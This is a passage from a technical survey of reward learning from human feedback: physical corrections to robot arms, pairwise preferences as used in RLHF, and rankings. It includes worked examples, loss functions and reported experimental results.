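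Twelve people tested this by correcting a real robot arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. In half the tasks, the researchers had removed the feature that the person needed to correct. The cautious robot had significantly lower regret in those tasks than one that learned from every push, but there was no detectable difference when the feature was present. Ignoring a push keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing, but doesn't teach it what the person wanted. Participants noticed less unintended learning with the cautious robot, but did not rate it significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted.

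The efficiency test can also be wrong in both directions. A beginner may push inefficiently when correcting something the robot does know about. Someone leaning over the arm might push it straight down to get it away from their face, which would look like an efficient request for a lower path. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) also applies the idea to demonstrations.

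*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) goes further by having the robot ask for the missing feature. When β̂ falls below a threshold, the robot stops and requests feature traces, in which the person guides the arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach closeness to a laptop, the person starts with the arm directly above the laptop and moves it away until they are comfortable with the distance.

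A trace contains far more information than a push because the feature's value should fall steadily along it, so any two points form a comparison. A trace of 100 points provides 4,950 comparisons. A small neural network learns the feature from these using the Bradley–Terry model, which allows for some wobble in the person's movement. The robot adds the feature to its list with a weight of zero, then updates its weights using the push it could not explain before.

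The researchers taught an arm six features in this way, including height above the table and staying out of people's personal space. With ten traces per feature, most of the learned features closely matched the intended ones across 10,000 test positions, many of them far from the traces. The arm learned the hardest feature, a penalty for passing between two objects, only roughly. The traces followed a plan for covering the space well, and ordinary users might choose less informative ones. The person must also be able to show the feature by moving the arm, which is harder for a feature such as slowing down near objects.

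### Corrections that make sense only together

A person sometimes needs more than one push to correct a robot's mistake. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, two robot arms carry a full grocery bag toward the wrong side of a table, and the person can push only one arm at a time. Pushing the first arm toward the correct side squeezes or stretches the bag, and pushing the second restores its shape. A robot that learns from each push separately will infer from the first that the bag's shape doesn't matter.

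The alternative is to score the whole series of K pushes. For each candidate set of weights w, the robot adds up the rewards of the trajectories that the pushes produced and subtracts the effort they took:

D(w) = Σₜ δᴷ⁻ᵗ r(Hₜ) − γ Σₜ ‖aₜ‖²,

where aₜ is push number t, Hₜ is the trajectory after that push, δ gives earlier trajectories less influence, and γ sets the cost of effort. It then compares this score with D\*(w), the best score that any series of K pushes could have achieved under the same weights:

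P(H₁, …, H\_K | w) ≈ exp(D(w) − D\*(w)).

Even someone who cares a great deal about the bag has to deform it briefly. The best possible series under that person's weights includes the same squeeze, so the squeeze is no longer evidence against those weights.

Nine people corrected two real robot arms by pushing them, and the robot had to identify which of three candidate rewards they had in mind. It was right 82% of the time when it used the whole series of pushes, 53% when it used only the final trajectory, and 31% when it treated each push separately, which is no better than guessing among three candidates. In a simpler simulation with one robot, the final trajectory was about as informative as the whole series, because one person could fix everything.

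Considering the whole series of corrections requires much more computation, because the robot has to search in advance, under every candidate reward, for the best times to push and the best forces to apply. This is manageable for three candidates, but not for every possible combination of several weights.

### Options the person never had

The robot can search for the best possible series only if it knows which pushes the person could have made. Any method that compares a correction with alternatives has this limitation.

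Suppose that the person can push the mug from R only to H, but the robot wrongly believes they could also have chosen M, the earlier trajectory with features (2, 0.5), which stays farther from the laptop. The robot is deciding between the true weights, (−1, −2), and (−1, 0), the weights of someone who doesn't care about the laptop. With β = 1 and equal starting probabilities, a push to H should barely lower the probability of the true weights, from 0.5 to 0.49. The robot instead lowers it to 0.36, because it infers that anyone who cared about the laptop would probably have chosen M.

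In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied how much harm such mistakes do. They had a simulated person choose from one set of possible demonstrations while the robot assumed another, in small gridworlds with lava to avoid. The median regret was zero for every type of mistake, because the robot's beliefs usually didn't shift enough to change what it did.

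They also proved that some mistakes cancel out on average. If the person would make the same choice from either of two sets, then mistaking the first set for the second increases regret by exactly as much as the opposite mistake reduces it. When both mistakes are equally likely, the expected regret is zero.

Some cases were much worse than the average. In these, the person's real options and the robot's imagined options each included some that the other lacked, and the best option overall was only in the robot's set. The person's best real option can then look like the worst in the robot's set, so the robot can learn the opposite of what the person wants. In one realistic example, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, and had to show a long one that crossed lava. The robot also imagined a path that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. It assumed that the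 person had rejected this safe path, and so learned a badly wrong reward.

These experiments used demonstrations, but corrections also have an implicit choice set. The basic update uses only R and H, so it doesn't require inventing options like M.

### What people reveal before they step in

Someone supervising a robot can intervene at any moment, so each moment they let it continue may also be evidence of what they want. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) used this evidence by comparing moments of the robot's motion before each correction.

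The model of steady decline described earlier predicted both the person's goal and the time of the correction more accurately than a model in which the robot's behavior first looks better to the person, then peaks and gets worse, and the algorithm has to work out when the peak occurred. Comparing each moment only with the next also worked better for finding the goal than comparing every earlier moment with every later one. This suggests that an intervention is better evidence of small changes in how acceptable the motion is than of a full ranking of everything that came before.

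The period before the correction contained a surprising amount of information about the goal. With a neural network, comparisons from that period alone gave a goal-inference error of 0.16, compared with 0.07 for detailed comparisons made after the correction. To test whether the order of scores mattered for predicting corrections, Wang and Fitzgerald shuffled the scores leading up to each one. Five of the six models they tested then made significantly worse predictions.

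These errors come from a favorable case, because the researchers told the models the true goal behind each correction during training. A robot in someone's kitchen would not know that goal.

Learning from the timing of corrections requires that people intervene for good reasons. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) notes that earlier work assumes that people correct a robot only when it departs significantly from the task's objective, and that they can accurately predict whether a correction is needed. When someone corrects a robot that is doing nothing wrong, the steady-decline model learns to assign a lower reward to behavior that was fine.

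### Learning a policy instead of a reward

Wang and Fitzgerald's method, like the others in this section, learns a reward, a function that scores behavior. The environment edits that Ngui, McBeth and Amato proposed in 2026 are also a way to learn a reward. Another approach is to learn a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, without first learning a reward.

MILE, a method by Korkmaz and Bıyık, learns a policy from both the timing and the content of interventions. As Wang and Fitzgerald describe it, MILE assumes that people step in when they expect their own policy to outperform the robot's by more than some threshold. It therefore learns both the policy the person would prefer and what the person expects the robot to do. This could account for someone who steps in because they misread the robot, which a model that assumes steadily falling reward cannot.

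Wang and Fitzgerald compared their method with a version of MILE they rebuilt to learn values. Their method did significantly better at finding the goal and predicting corrections, and the rebuilt version became worse at finding the goals of people it had not seen in training. Because they changed what MILE learns, the comparison does not show that learning a reward is better than learning a policy.

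The same choice arises with text. When a user edits a language model's draft, the original corresponds to R and the edited version to H. A developer can learn a reward that scores the edited version higher and use it to judge later drafts, or can train the model directly to write more like the edited version. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* takes the second approach.

Edits can mislead a learner in the same ways as pushes. Someone who shortens a paragraph may delete a fact they wanted to keep, or move a sentence in a way that makes sense only after a second pass. The model may also assume the user rejected a better wording when they never thought of it. An unchanged draft is particularly hard to interpret, because the user may have liked it, run out of time or not read it.

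## The case for pairwise preferences: learning from which of two behaviors is better

Correcting a motion requires a person to produce at least part of a better one, while comparing two motions only requires them to recognize which is better. Nobody can take hold of a simulated one-legged robot and guide it through a backflip, and few people could write down what each joint should do at each moment, but almost anyone can tell which of two attempts came closer to a backflip.

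Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made this argument for robots with many joints and a body unlike ours. They also asked people to compare clips rather than score them, because people's scores were less consistent. Someone who gives the first clip a 7 has to remember, hundreds of clips later, what a 7 meant.

Comparisons can also be easier to learn from than numerical scores. On simulated robot tasks, with no humans giving feedback and so no human inconsistency, an algorithm that received error-free comparisons did much better than one that received the exact total reward of each clip. Christiano and colleagues think this is probably because rewards varied so widely in size that the exact totals were hard to fit. On Atari games, where they had reduced rewards to little more than a plus or minus sign, neither kind of feedback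 was consistently better.

### The training loop

The standard procedure collects answers about short segments of trajectories and uses them to train a reward model, a learned function that predicts reward. It repeats four steps:

1. The machine acts under its current policy, and the algorithm cuts pairs of segments from the resulting trajectories.
2. A person watches each pair and says which segment is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't compare them.
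3. The algorithm fits the reward model to all the answers so far.
4. Reinforcement learning improves the policy, using the reward model's predictions as the reward.

The reward model r̂ is usually a neural network that gives a reward to each moment, and the reward of a segment σ is the sum over its moments. The Bradley–Terry model, with β = 1, turns the difference between two such sums into P̂, the predicted probability of an answer. The algorithm then adjusts r̂ to minimize the cross-entropy loss over all the answers,

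loss(r̂) = −Σ [μ₁ log P̂(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) + μ₂ log P̂(σ₂ preferred to σ₁)],

where μ₁ is 1 if the person chose the first segment, 0 if they chose the second and ½ if they called it a tie, and μ₂ is 1 − μ₁. Pairs that the person couldn't compare are left out. An answer to which the model gave a probability of 0.83 adds 0.19 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.17 adds 1.77. Minimizing the loss therefore finds the reward function that makes the recorded answers most likely.

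Christiano and colleagues modified the Bradley–Terry model by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps every predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95. Without this assumption, a careless answer to an easy question could greatly increase the loss.

People have to keep comparing behaviors throughout training because the policy keeps producing behavior that nobody has judged. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies.

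### One gradient step on the mug pair

The mug example shows what step 3 does with a single answer. Suppose the robot starts with weights of (0, −2), as it did before the push, and the person says trajectory H, with features (1, 1.2), is better than R, with features (3, 1). The robot scores H at −2.4 and R at −2, so it gives this answer a probability of 1 / (1 + e^0.4), or 0.40, and the loss is 0.91.

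For a linear reward, a gradient step on this loss is

w ← w + η · (1 − P̂) · (φ(H) − φ(R)),

where η is the step size and P̂ is the probability the model gave to the person's answer. With η = 0.5, the new weights are

(0, −2) + 0.5 · 0.60 · (−2, 0.2) = (−0.60, −1.94).

The probability of the answer rises to 0.69 and the loss falls to 0.37.

This is the correction update multiplied by 1 − P̂, which measures how unexpected the answer was. The push moved the weights to (−1, −1.9). The comparison moves them 60% as far, and a second step on the same answer would move them only 31% as far. The direction is the same, so the comparison also mistakenly weakens the laptop weight.

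### What a few hours of answers achieved in 2017

Christiano and colleagues hired contractors, gave them a one- or two-sentence description of each task, and showed them pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds. The contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and each task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

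| Task | Human answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Close to training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Substantial learning on most, sometimes matching the true reward |
| One-legged robot doing backflips | 900 | Repeated flips, landing upright |
| Two-legged robot running on one leg | 800 | Learned to move forward on one leg |
| Driving level with other cars in a game | 1,300 | Stayed level for much of the time |

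The first two rows test the method on tasks that have a true reward to compare against. The other three tasks had no reward function, and the method was designed for tasks like these. The two robot behaviors each took less than an hour of human time.

Agents trained on human answers sometimes did better than agents trained on the true reward. In the driving game Enduro, an agent seldom passes another car by chance, so it rarely earns the reward it could learn from. People tended to prefer clips that showed any progress toward passing, so the agent could start learning sooner. But in the game Q\*bert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

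The human results came from a single training run per robot task. The researchers themselves supplied the answers for the three new behaviors, so ordinary users might have needed to give more. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per answer but less per frame, and cutting clips below a second or two saved people hardly any time.

### Human comparisons in current training

This procedure became far more widely known through language models than through robots. With language models, a person compares two responses to the same request instead of two trajectories. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on training language models after their initial training on text, places this preference stage after models learn to follow instructions and before reinforcement learning on reasoning and longer tasks. It notes that the judge is now more often a small neural network trained to predict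 human taste than a person. A program can often check answers in mathematics and code, so training on those tasks doesn't need a person or network to judge which response is better.

Developers still collect human comparisons. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the jobs of the company's paid crowd workers, as does the later card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Neither passage indicates how much these answers affect training.

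The Chinese developer DeepSeek has moved further from the standard procedure by replacing the usual reward model, which needs extensive human annotation, with a language model that judges responses against written criteria (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). The model being trained also acts as the judge, and it learns to judge from a minimal set of human annotations.

Other researchers use human comparisons to train judges of this kind. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) trains a model to predict people's comparisons of responses and their labels of which responses leak private information, then uses that model to provide the reward for training another. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trains its reward models entirely on pairs, including more than 36,000 from HelpSteer3, a dataset labeled by majority vote among people.

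Some methods leave out the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model directly on the pairs. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) point out in *SP3O* that DPO assumes that each action has only one possible outcome and that both behaviors start from the same situation. These assumptions fit two answers to the same request better than two clips of a robot. Their method needs neither assumption, and they tested it on simulated robots and a language model.

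Recent work on robots has reduced the number of answers needed. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (*STAR*, 2025) taught robots to march, prowl, jump high and do a backflip with 50 human answers for each skill. Teaching the backflip to the same type of one-legged robot had taken 900 answers in 2017, although nobody has compared the quality of the two flips. All of these experiments were in simulation, and Bai and colleagues name physical robots as a next step.

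### What people judge when they watch a segment

The loss above assumes that people prefer the segment with the higher total reward. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue that people instead judge each segment by its regret, which is the reward lost because the decisions in it fall short of the best possible behavior. The analysis of corrections used "regret" differently, to mean the reward a machine loses while it is still learning.

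Write logistic(x) for 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) and Σr(σ) for the total reward of a segment. The summed-reward model is

P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = logistic(Σr(σ₁) − Σr(σ₂)).

For the regret model, let V\*(s) be the most reward that anyone could still collect from state s onward. When actions have certain outcomes, the regret of a segment is

regret(σ) = V\*(start) − (Σr(σ) + V\*(end)),

and the probability of an answer is

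P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = logistic(regret(σ₂) − regret(σ₁)).

Suppose that a delivery van loses 1 for every move until it reaches its destination, which is five moves away. In one segment it makes two moves toward the destination, and in the other it makes two moves away. Both segments have a total reward of −2, so the summed-reward model predicts that people will choose each one half the time. But the first van ends up three moves from the destination and the second ends up seven away. Their regrets are

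−5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 for the van that moves closer,

−5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 for the van that moves away,

and the regret model predicts that people will choose the first van with probability 0.98.

The two models can also predict opposite preferences. Knox and colleagues describe two clips. In the first, a car speeds toward a brick wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because only the second contains any damage, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

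When outcomes depend on chance, the regret model adds up the expected reward lost by each decision. Buying a lottery ticket therefore counts as a bad decision even in a segment where the ticket wins.

Knox and colleagues tested which model fits people better by teaching online workers the rewards in a small delivery game and then asking them to compare pairs of segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 answers from 50 participants. The average loss was 0.57 under the regret model and 0.62 under the summed-reward model, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The difference between the models is clear but modest, and corresponds to giving people's actual answers a typical probability of about 0.57 instead of 0.54.

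In another test, among pairs with the same difference in total reward, people still tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more. Rewards learned with the regret model also produced near-optimal driving more often than those learned with the summed-reward model when the training set had about 90 answers or fewer. With about 180 or more, both models always produced near-optimal driving. These results include a second batch of answers that Knox and colleagues collected solely to help the summed-reward model. Without that batch, that model did worse than driving at random.

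The regret model also has drawbacks. To compute V\*, the algorithm has to find or approximate the best possible behavior under each reward function it considers. The model also assumes that people can recognize optimal behavior, which is in tension with the main argument for comparisons, that people can judge things they don't know how to do. Assmus and colleagues make a similar objection and propose a middle course, in which people judge a segment by its total reward plus the reward they expect to follow if the machine carries on as it is. Someone watching the van drive away from its destination would then rate that segment lower without knowing the best route.

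People's answers also depend on how researchers ask. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught some participants to compare segments by total reward and others by regret. Both groups' answers moved significantly closer to the model they had learned. Answers based on regret also led to better learned rewards, while those based on total reward led to comparatively poor ones. When participants moved on to a different game, only the training in total reward still had an effect. The researchers suspect that calculating regret while learning a new game was too tiring.

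The dispute matters most for short segments. If two complete trajectories start from the same state and chance plays no part, the two models make identical predictions, so the mug example is unaffected. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares whole trajectories for this reason, although this makes it harder to learn which part of a trajectory was good. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add that most training of language models treats a response as a single decision, which also largely removes the difference. The difference could reappear as models are trained on tasks with many steps.

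### What comparisons cannot identify

Under the summed-reward model, even unlimited comparisons don't fully determine the reward. For example, comparisons between segments of equal length can't detect a constant added to the reward at every step. If the van gained 1 per move instead of losing 1, the total for every two-move segment would rise by 4, and the differences between segments would stay the same. But a van that earns 1 for every move should never arrive, and a robot arm might likewise keep the mug in the air forever.

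This is harmless when every trajectory lasts equally long, or when the reward model scores only whole trajectories, because the constant then raises every total by the same amount. In tasks that can end early, Knox and colleagues found that the summed-reward model performed catastrophically unless they corrected for the constant. The regret model avoids the problem because adding a constant changes which behavior is optimal, and therefore which answers the model predicts.

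If people never make mistakes, comparisons also show only which option has the higher reward, not how much higher it is. If 83 of 100 answers favor H over R, the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 gives a reward difference of log(0.83 / 0.17), or about 1.6. If all 100 favor H, the difference could be 5 or 500.

Knowing only the order of outcomes is not enough when a machine has to take risks. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a safe action earns 0, and a risky one is equally likely to win some amount or lose 10. Error-free comparisons of the outcomes always rank winning first, the safe result second and losing last. But the risky action is worth taking if the win is 11 and not if it is 9, and the comparisons are the same in both cases. Occasional mistakes would help show how far apart the outcomes are in value, because people confuse close options more often than distant ones.

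For these reasons, a reward model's score has no meaning by itself. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their model's scores to an average of zero before training the policy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging a reward model by how well it predicts new comparisons, how accurate its probabilities are and what behavior it leads to, rather than treating its score as an absolute amount of value.

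### When a model fits a few answers too closely

The loss also has a weakness when answers are scarce. It keeps falling as the reward model widens the gap in predicted reward between the preferred segment and the other one, so its minimum lies at an infinite gap. Bai and colleagues argue that this makes a reward model overconfident about the few pairs it has seen and inaccurate about everything else.

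Suppose the robot with the mug keeps training on its single answer. After about a thousand steps with η = 0.5, its weights are roughly (−4.0, −1.6), and it gives the answer a probability of 0.9995, while the true probability is 0.83. It fits the answer almost perfectly but has learned the wrong priorities. It gives height two and a half times as much weight as closeness to the laptop, although the person cares twice as much about the laptop as about height.

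Training a policy on such a reward model makes the problem worse. Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate the value of each action, meaning the total reward that will follow it, and favor the actions with the highest estimates. They therefore tend to pick actions whose value they have overestimated by chance. In a simulated running task, Bai and colleagues found that two earlier methods overestimated the value of their own behavior by 32% and 25%.

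Their method, STAR, adds two safeguards. The first treats each answer as slightly uncertain, replacing a label of 1 with 1 − ε and a label of 0 with ε. The loss then has its minimum at a finite gap of

log((1 − ε) / ε).

With ε = 0.17, the mug robot would stop at a gap of about 1.6 and weights of about (−0.99, −1.90), close to the true ones. This case is favorable, because a real robot doesn't know how often the person errs and its other weights may start out wrong. Bai and colleagues found that a larger ε helped when there were few answers, but too large a value introduced new errors.

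The second safeguard makes a cautious estimate of value, using only actions that the machine has already tried, and penalizes the policy for straying from what that estimate supports. With STAR, the overestimate in the running task fell to 7%. Removing either safeguard reduced performance on all three tasks in which Bai and colleagues tested this:

| Version | Running (total reward) | Opening a window (success) | Sweeping an object into place (success) |
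|---|---|---|---|
| Both safeguards | 713.5 | 65.0% | 81.2% |
| No limit on the gap | 609.2 | 50.0% | 59.7% |
| No cautious estimate | 579.7 | 41.2% | 51.4% |
| Neither | 491.5 | 10.0% | 41.6% |

In these tasks, a script generated the answers from the true reward, so the answers contained no human error. STAR's advantage was smaller when Bai and colleagues trained on a dataset of real human answers and recorded behavior. It averaged 58.7 on maze tasks and 91.5 on walking and hopping tasks, compared with 55.9 and 88.7 for the best competing preference method. On tasks where a robot arm handles objects, STAR averaged 77.0, slightly below another method's 79.3.

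## The case for rankings: getting more from each question

A comparison has only two possible answers, so a robot with a lot to learn has to ask for many comparisons. A ranking answers several at once, three if the person ranks three motions and fifteen if they rank six. Researchers who favor rankings argue that they yield more information per question and can reveal differences between people that comparisons sometimes miss.

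### Ranking as repeated choice

The usual model of a ranking is the Plackett–Luce model, in which the person picks the best option on the list, then the best of those that remain, and so on. Each choice follows the Boltzmann-rational model, so the probability that someone ranks K trajectories in the order ξ₁, ξ₂, …, ξ\_K is

P(ξ₁, …, ξ\_K) = Πᵢ [exp(β · r(ξᵢ)) / Σ\_{j≥i} exp(β · r(ξⱼ))].

The sum at each step covers only the options not yet ranked. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

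In the mug example, suppose the robot shows the person R, H and the third trajectory, M, whose rewards are −5, −3.4 and −3. With β = 1,

P(M first) = e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e⁻³·⁴ + e⁻⁵) = 0.55.

The person then puts H before R with probability 0.83, as when comparing only those two, so

P(M, H, R) = 0.55 × 0.83 = 0.46.

The person therefore gives the correct order a little less than half the time. The most likely mistake is to swap M and H, which are close in value. This gives the order H, M, R, which has a probability of 0.33. R comes last in 79% of rankings.

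### How much one answer can convey

Information theory measures the information in an answer in bits. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when yes and no are equally likely. If people never make mistakes, a comparison of two options conveys at most 1 bit. Picking the best of K options conveys at most log₂ K bits, and ranking all K conveys at most log₂(K!) bits, because there are K! possible orders.

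| Options shown | Picking the best | Ranking them all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 3 | 1.58 bits | 2.58 bits |
| 4 | 2 bits | 4.58 bits |
| 5 | 2.32 bits | 6.91 bits |

Ranking three options can thus convey slightly more than picking the best of five. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) found a similar pattern in two simulated domains, driving a car safely down a highway and guiding a spacecraft to a landing pad. A simulated person answered 25 queries of three or five trajectories, either picking the best or ranking them all. The researchers ran each version eight times and measured how closely the learned weights matched the direction of the true ones.

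For lists of the same length, ranking led to significantly better weights than picking the best. Ranking three options also did as well as picking the best of five. Needing fewer queries saves time, because in a later study with a real robot, the robot took about 45 seconds to compute each one. But the people in that study compared pairs, so all the evidence for rankings comes from simulated people who answered as the model assumes.

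The bit counts are also upper limits, and real answers can provide far less information. Earlier, the robot with the mug was choosing among three equally probable sets of weights: the true ones, those of someone who hardly minds height and those of someone who likes the mug held high. With β = 1, comparing H with R provides an average of 0.31 bits about which set is right. Adding M to the list raises this only to 0.34, because all three kinds of people would put M first about equally often. The robot might have learned much more from a different third motion.

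### Several people in one dataset

Rankings have another advantage when people with different preferences contribute to the same dataset. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot putting away a banana. The middle shelf is for fruit but is full, the top shelf has space but holds cooked meals, and the bottom shelf is nearly empty but is for toys. People disagree about which shelf is best, and a single reward fitted to everyone's answers may suit nobody.

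Learning a separate reward for each person would leave little data for each one. It also wouldn't help with someone whose preferences change, such as a timid driver who becomes aggressive when in a hurry. Myers and colleagues instead assume that each ranking comes from one of G reward functions, without knowing which:

P(ranking) = Σ\_g α\_g · P(ranking | r\_g),

where α\_g is the share of rankings that come from reward r\_g. The algorithm learns both the rewards and the shares.

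Pairs can make this impossible, as *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows with a simple case. Suppose half the people who judge the mug's motions have weights of (−1, −2) and the other half have the opposite, (1, 2). Whichever two motions the robot shows, the answers split 50–50, as they would if everyone answered at random. Choices among three motions reveal the disagreement. Random answers would give each motion a third, but these people pick R 41% of the time, M 33% and H only 26%, because H is the middle option for both groups.

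Chidambaram and colleagues prove that if each person answers only one question, comparisons between two options can't always identify how the weights vary across the population, even with an unlimited number of people. If the reward is linear and the options are varied enough, it is enough for each person to choose once among three options.

This failure may be rare with only a few groups. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues proved in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) that pairwise comparisons can distinguish two groups who judge at least five items, except in special cases, such as the half-and-half example, that rewards drawn at random would almost never produce.

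However, the problem is general if each option's value varies continuously across people. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) assumes that these values follow a joint normal distribution and studies the correlations between them. MIT News' *When it comes to predicting people's preferences* gives the example that voters who favor gun control are more likely to favor government-sponsored child care. Any set of pairwise probabilities fits infinitely many patterns of correlation, but best-of-three choices determine the pattern.

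The Plackett–Luce model can't represent such correlations, so it predicts choices poorly when a list contains near-duplicates. Suppose the person chooses between H and M, and the robot then adds a motion almost identical to M. The model predicts that the probability of choosing H will fall from 0.40 to 0.25. A real person would probably treat the two similar motions as one option and choose H about as often as before. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues describe the classic version of this problem, in which adding a second kind of red bus wrongly lowers the predicted popularity of the blue bus.

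For their own method, Myers and colleagues use a condition that guarantees that rankings of K options can separate G rewards, again apart from rare special cases:

G ≤ ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋!

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. This calls for lists of six to separate two rewards, and lists of eight for up to six rewards. The results for three options show that shorter lists can sometimes be enough.

In simulations with two rewards and 15 rankings of six trajectories, the error of the two-reward model fell steadily, while the median error of a one-reward model hardly changed. Myers and colleagues then had 24 people rank simulated spacecraft landings. For each list, people were told to favor either landing softly or staying in the air as long as possible, and the algorithm wasn't given this instruction. Another 26 people ranked videos of a robot shelving a banana. Both studies compared ways of choosing the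 lists, but neither tested whether rankings work better than pairs. The method also requires the number of rewards to be set in advance.

### Learning from demonstrations already in order

People can also rank recorded demonstrations, including poor ones. Brown, Goo and colleagues introduced a method for this, T-REX, in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019). A neural network assigns a reward to each state and is trained to give higher-ranked demonstrations higher total rewards. T-REX splits the ranking into pairs and applies the Bradley–Terry loss to each, rather than using the Plackett–Luce formula. Twelve ranked demonstrations therefore provide 66 comparisons.

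Ranking demonstrations can help a robot do better than the best one. Suppose someone carries the mug at heights of 50, 40 and 30 cm and ranks the lowest motion first. A robot that copied the best demonstration would stay at 30 cm, but one that had learned to penalize height might try 20 cm. T-REX significantly outperformed its demonstrators, including on Atari games, and tolerated a modest number of ranking errors. But the trend may not continue, since a person who likes 30 cm better than 40 cm may not want the mug dragged across the table.

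Some methods reduce or remove the work of ranking. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) generates rankings by adding noise, on the assumption that noisier behavior is worse. In *TROFI* (2025), someone ranks only part of a fixed collection of recordings. The algorithm learns a reward from that part and uses the reward to score the whole collection. A policy can then learn from the scored recordings without new trials.

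### Whether longer lists are worth the effort

An objection to rankings is that longer lists take longer to judge. A ranking conveys many bits partly because the person makes many judgments to produce it. In *Decreasing Annotation Burden of Pairwise Comparisons with Human-in-the-Loop Sorting* (2022), two annotators ranked 50 medical images using a sorting algorithm that chose which pairs to show them. They needed 206 and 211 comparisons, compared with 1,225 to cover every pair. An expert took longer over each comparison when sorting, 3.17 seconds instead of 1.23, but finished in 10.6 minutes instead of 25.1. Sorting avoided unnecessary comparisons, but each answer still conveyed only about one bit, since a full ranking of 50 images conveys log₂(50!), or about 214, bits.

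Theory also gave reasons for doubt. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) considers the problem of finding the best of n options when people only name the winner from each list. The number of answers needed is of order

(n/ε²) · ln(1/δ),

where ε is the tolerated error and δ is the allowed chance of failure. The length of the list doesn't appear, so lists of ten need as many answers as pairs. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) reaches the same conclusion for putting all n options in order. These results don't contradict the bit counts, which assume error-free answers. They cover the worst case, in which the options are so close in value that people often choose wrongly. The first paper also found that learning does speed up when people rank the top few options instead of naming only the winner.

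For linear rewards, several earlier guarantees covered full rankings but became weaker as the lists grew. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, proved one that improves. They assume that people follow the Plackett–Luce model and that the reward is linear in d known features, with weights whose length is at most B. In each round, a situation arrives at random, such as a request to a language model, and the algorithm chooses up to K responses for someone to rank. It builds each list to have the highest average uncertainty. After T rounds, the expected reward lost by acting on the learned weights is at most of order

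(d/T) · √(Σₜ 1/|Sₜ|) + d²K⁴/(κT),

where |Sₜ| is the number of responses in round t and κ = e^(−6B). This leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

If every list contains K responses, the first term becomes d/√(KT). Ranking eight responses instead of two therefore halves this term, or reaches the same value in a quarter of the rounds. But the term depends on K and T only through their product, which is the total number of responses people have to look at. A hundred rankings of six therefore give the same first term as 300 pairs. Under this guarantee, longer lists reduce the number of questions but not how much people have to watch or read. Lee and colleagues also proved that no method can do better than order d/(K√T), so longer lists may help more than their guarantee shows.

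The second term shrinks faster as T grows but starts out very large. If we ignore the omitted factors, then with five features, lists of five and B = 1, it would stay larger than the first term for about eight trillion rounds, so the guarantee is about the very long run.

In experiments, the benefit appeared much sooner. With five features and 100 possible responses, longer lists led to smaller losses within 200 rounds. The same happened on two real question-and-answer datasets with lists of up to seven, although a reward model, not people, supplied the rankings. The algorithm worked better when it split each ranking into pairs and treated them as independent, which also removes the factor K⁴ from the second term. Lee and colleagues note that developers already split rankings this way when training language models. In *Beyond Pairwise*, Tang and Feng propose training language models directly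 on multi-way choices and on rankings of the top few responses, with DPO as a special case.

A machine judge doesn't tire of long lists, but its rankings don't always work better than its pairs. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, had a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text, judge images of a simulated robot arm. They asked it four questions per training step and trained five policies for each task and type of feedback. The average success rates were:

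| Judgment | Opening a drawer | Closing a door | Pressing a button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better of 2 | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Ranking of 3 | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Ranking of 4 | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Ranking of 5 | 81% | 54% | 26% |

No list length was best on every task. The results varied so much between training runs that small differences mean little. Because the robot chose its images at random, many lists may have contained images that were hard to tell apart or gave it no new information.

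### Turning ratings into rankings

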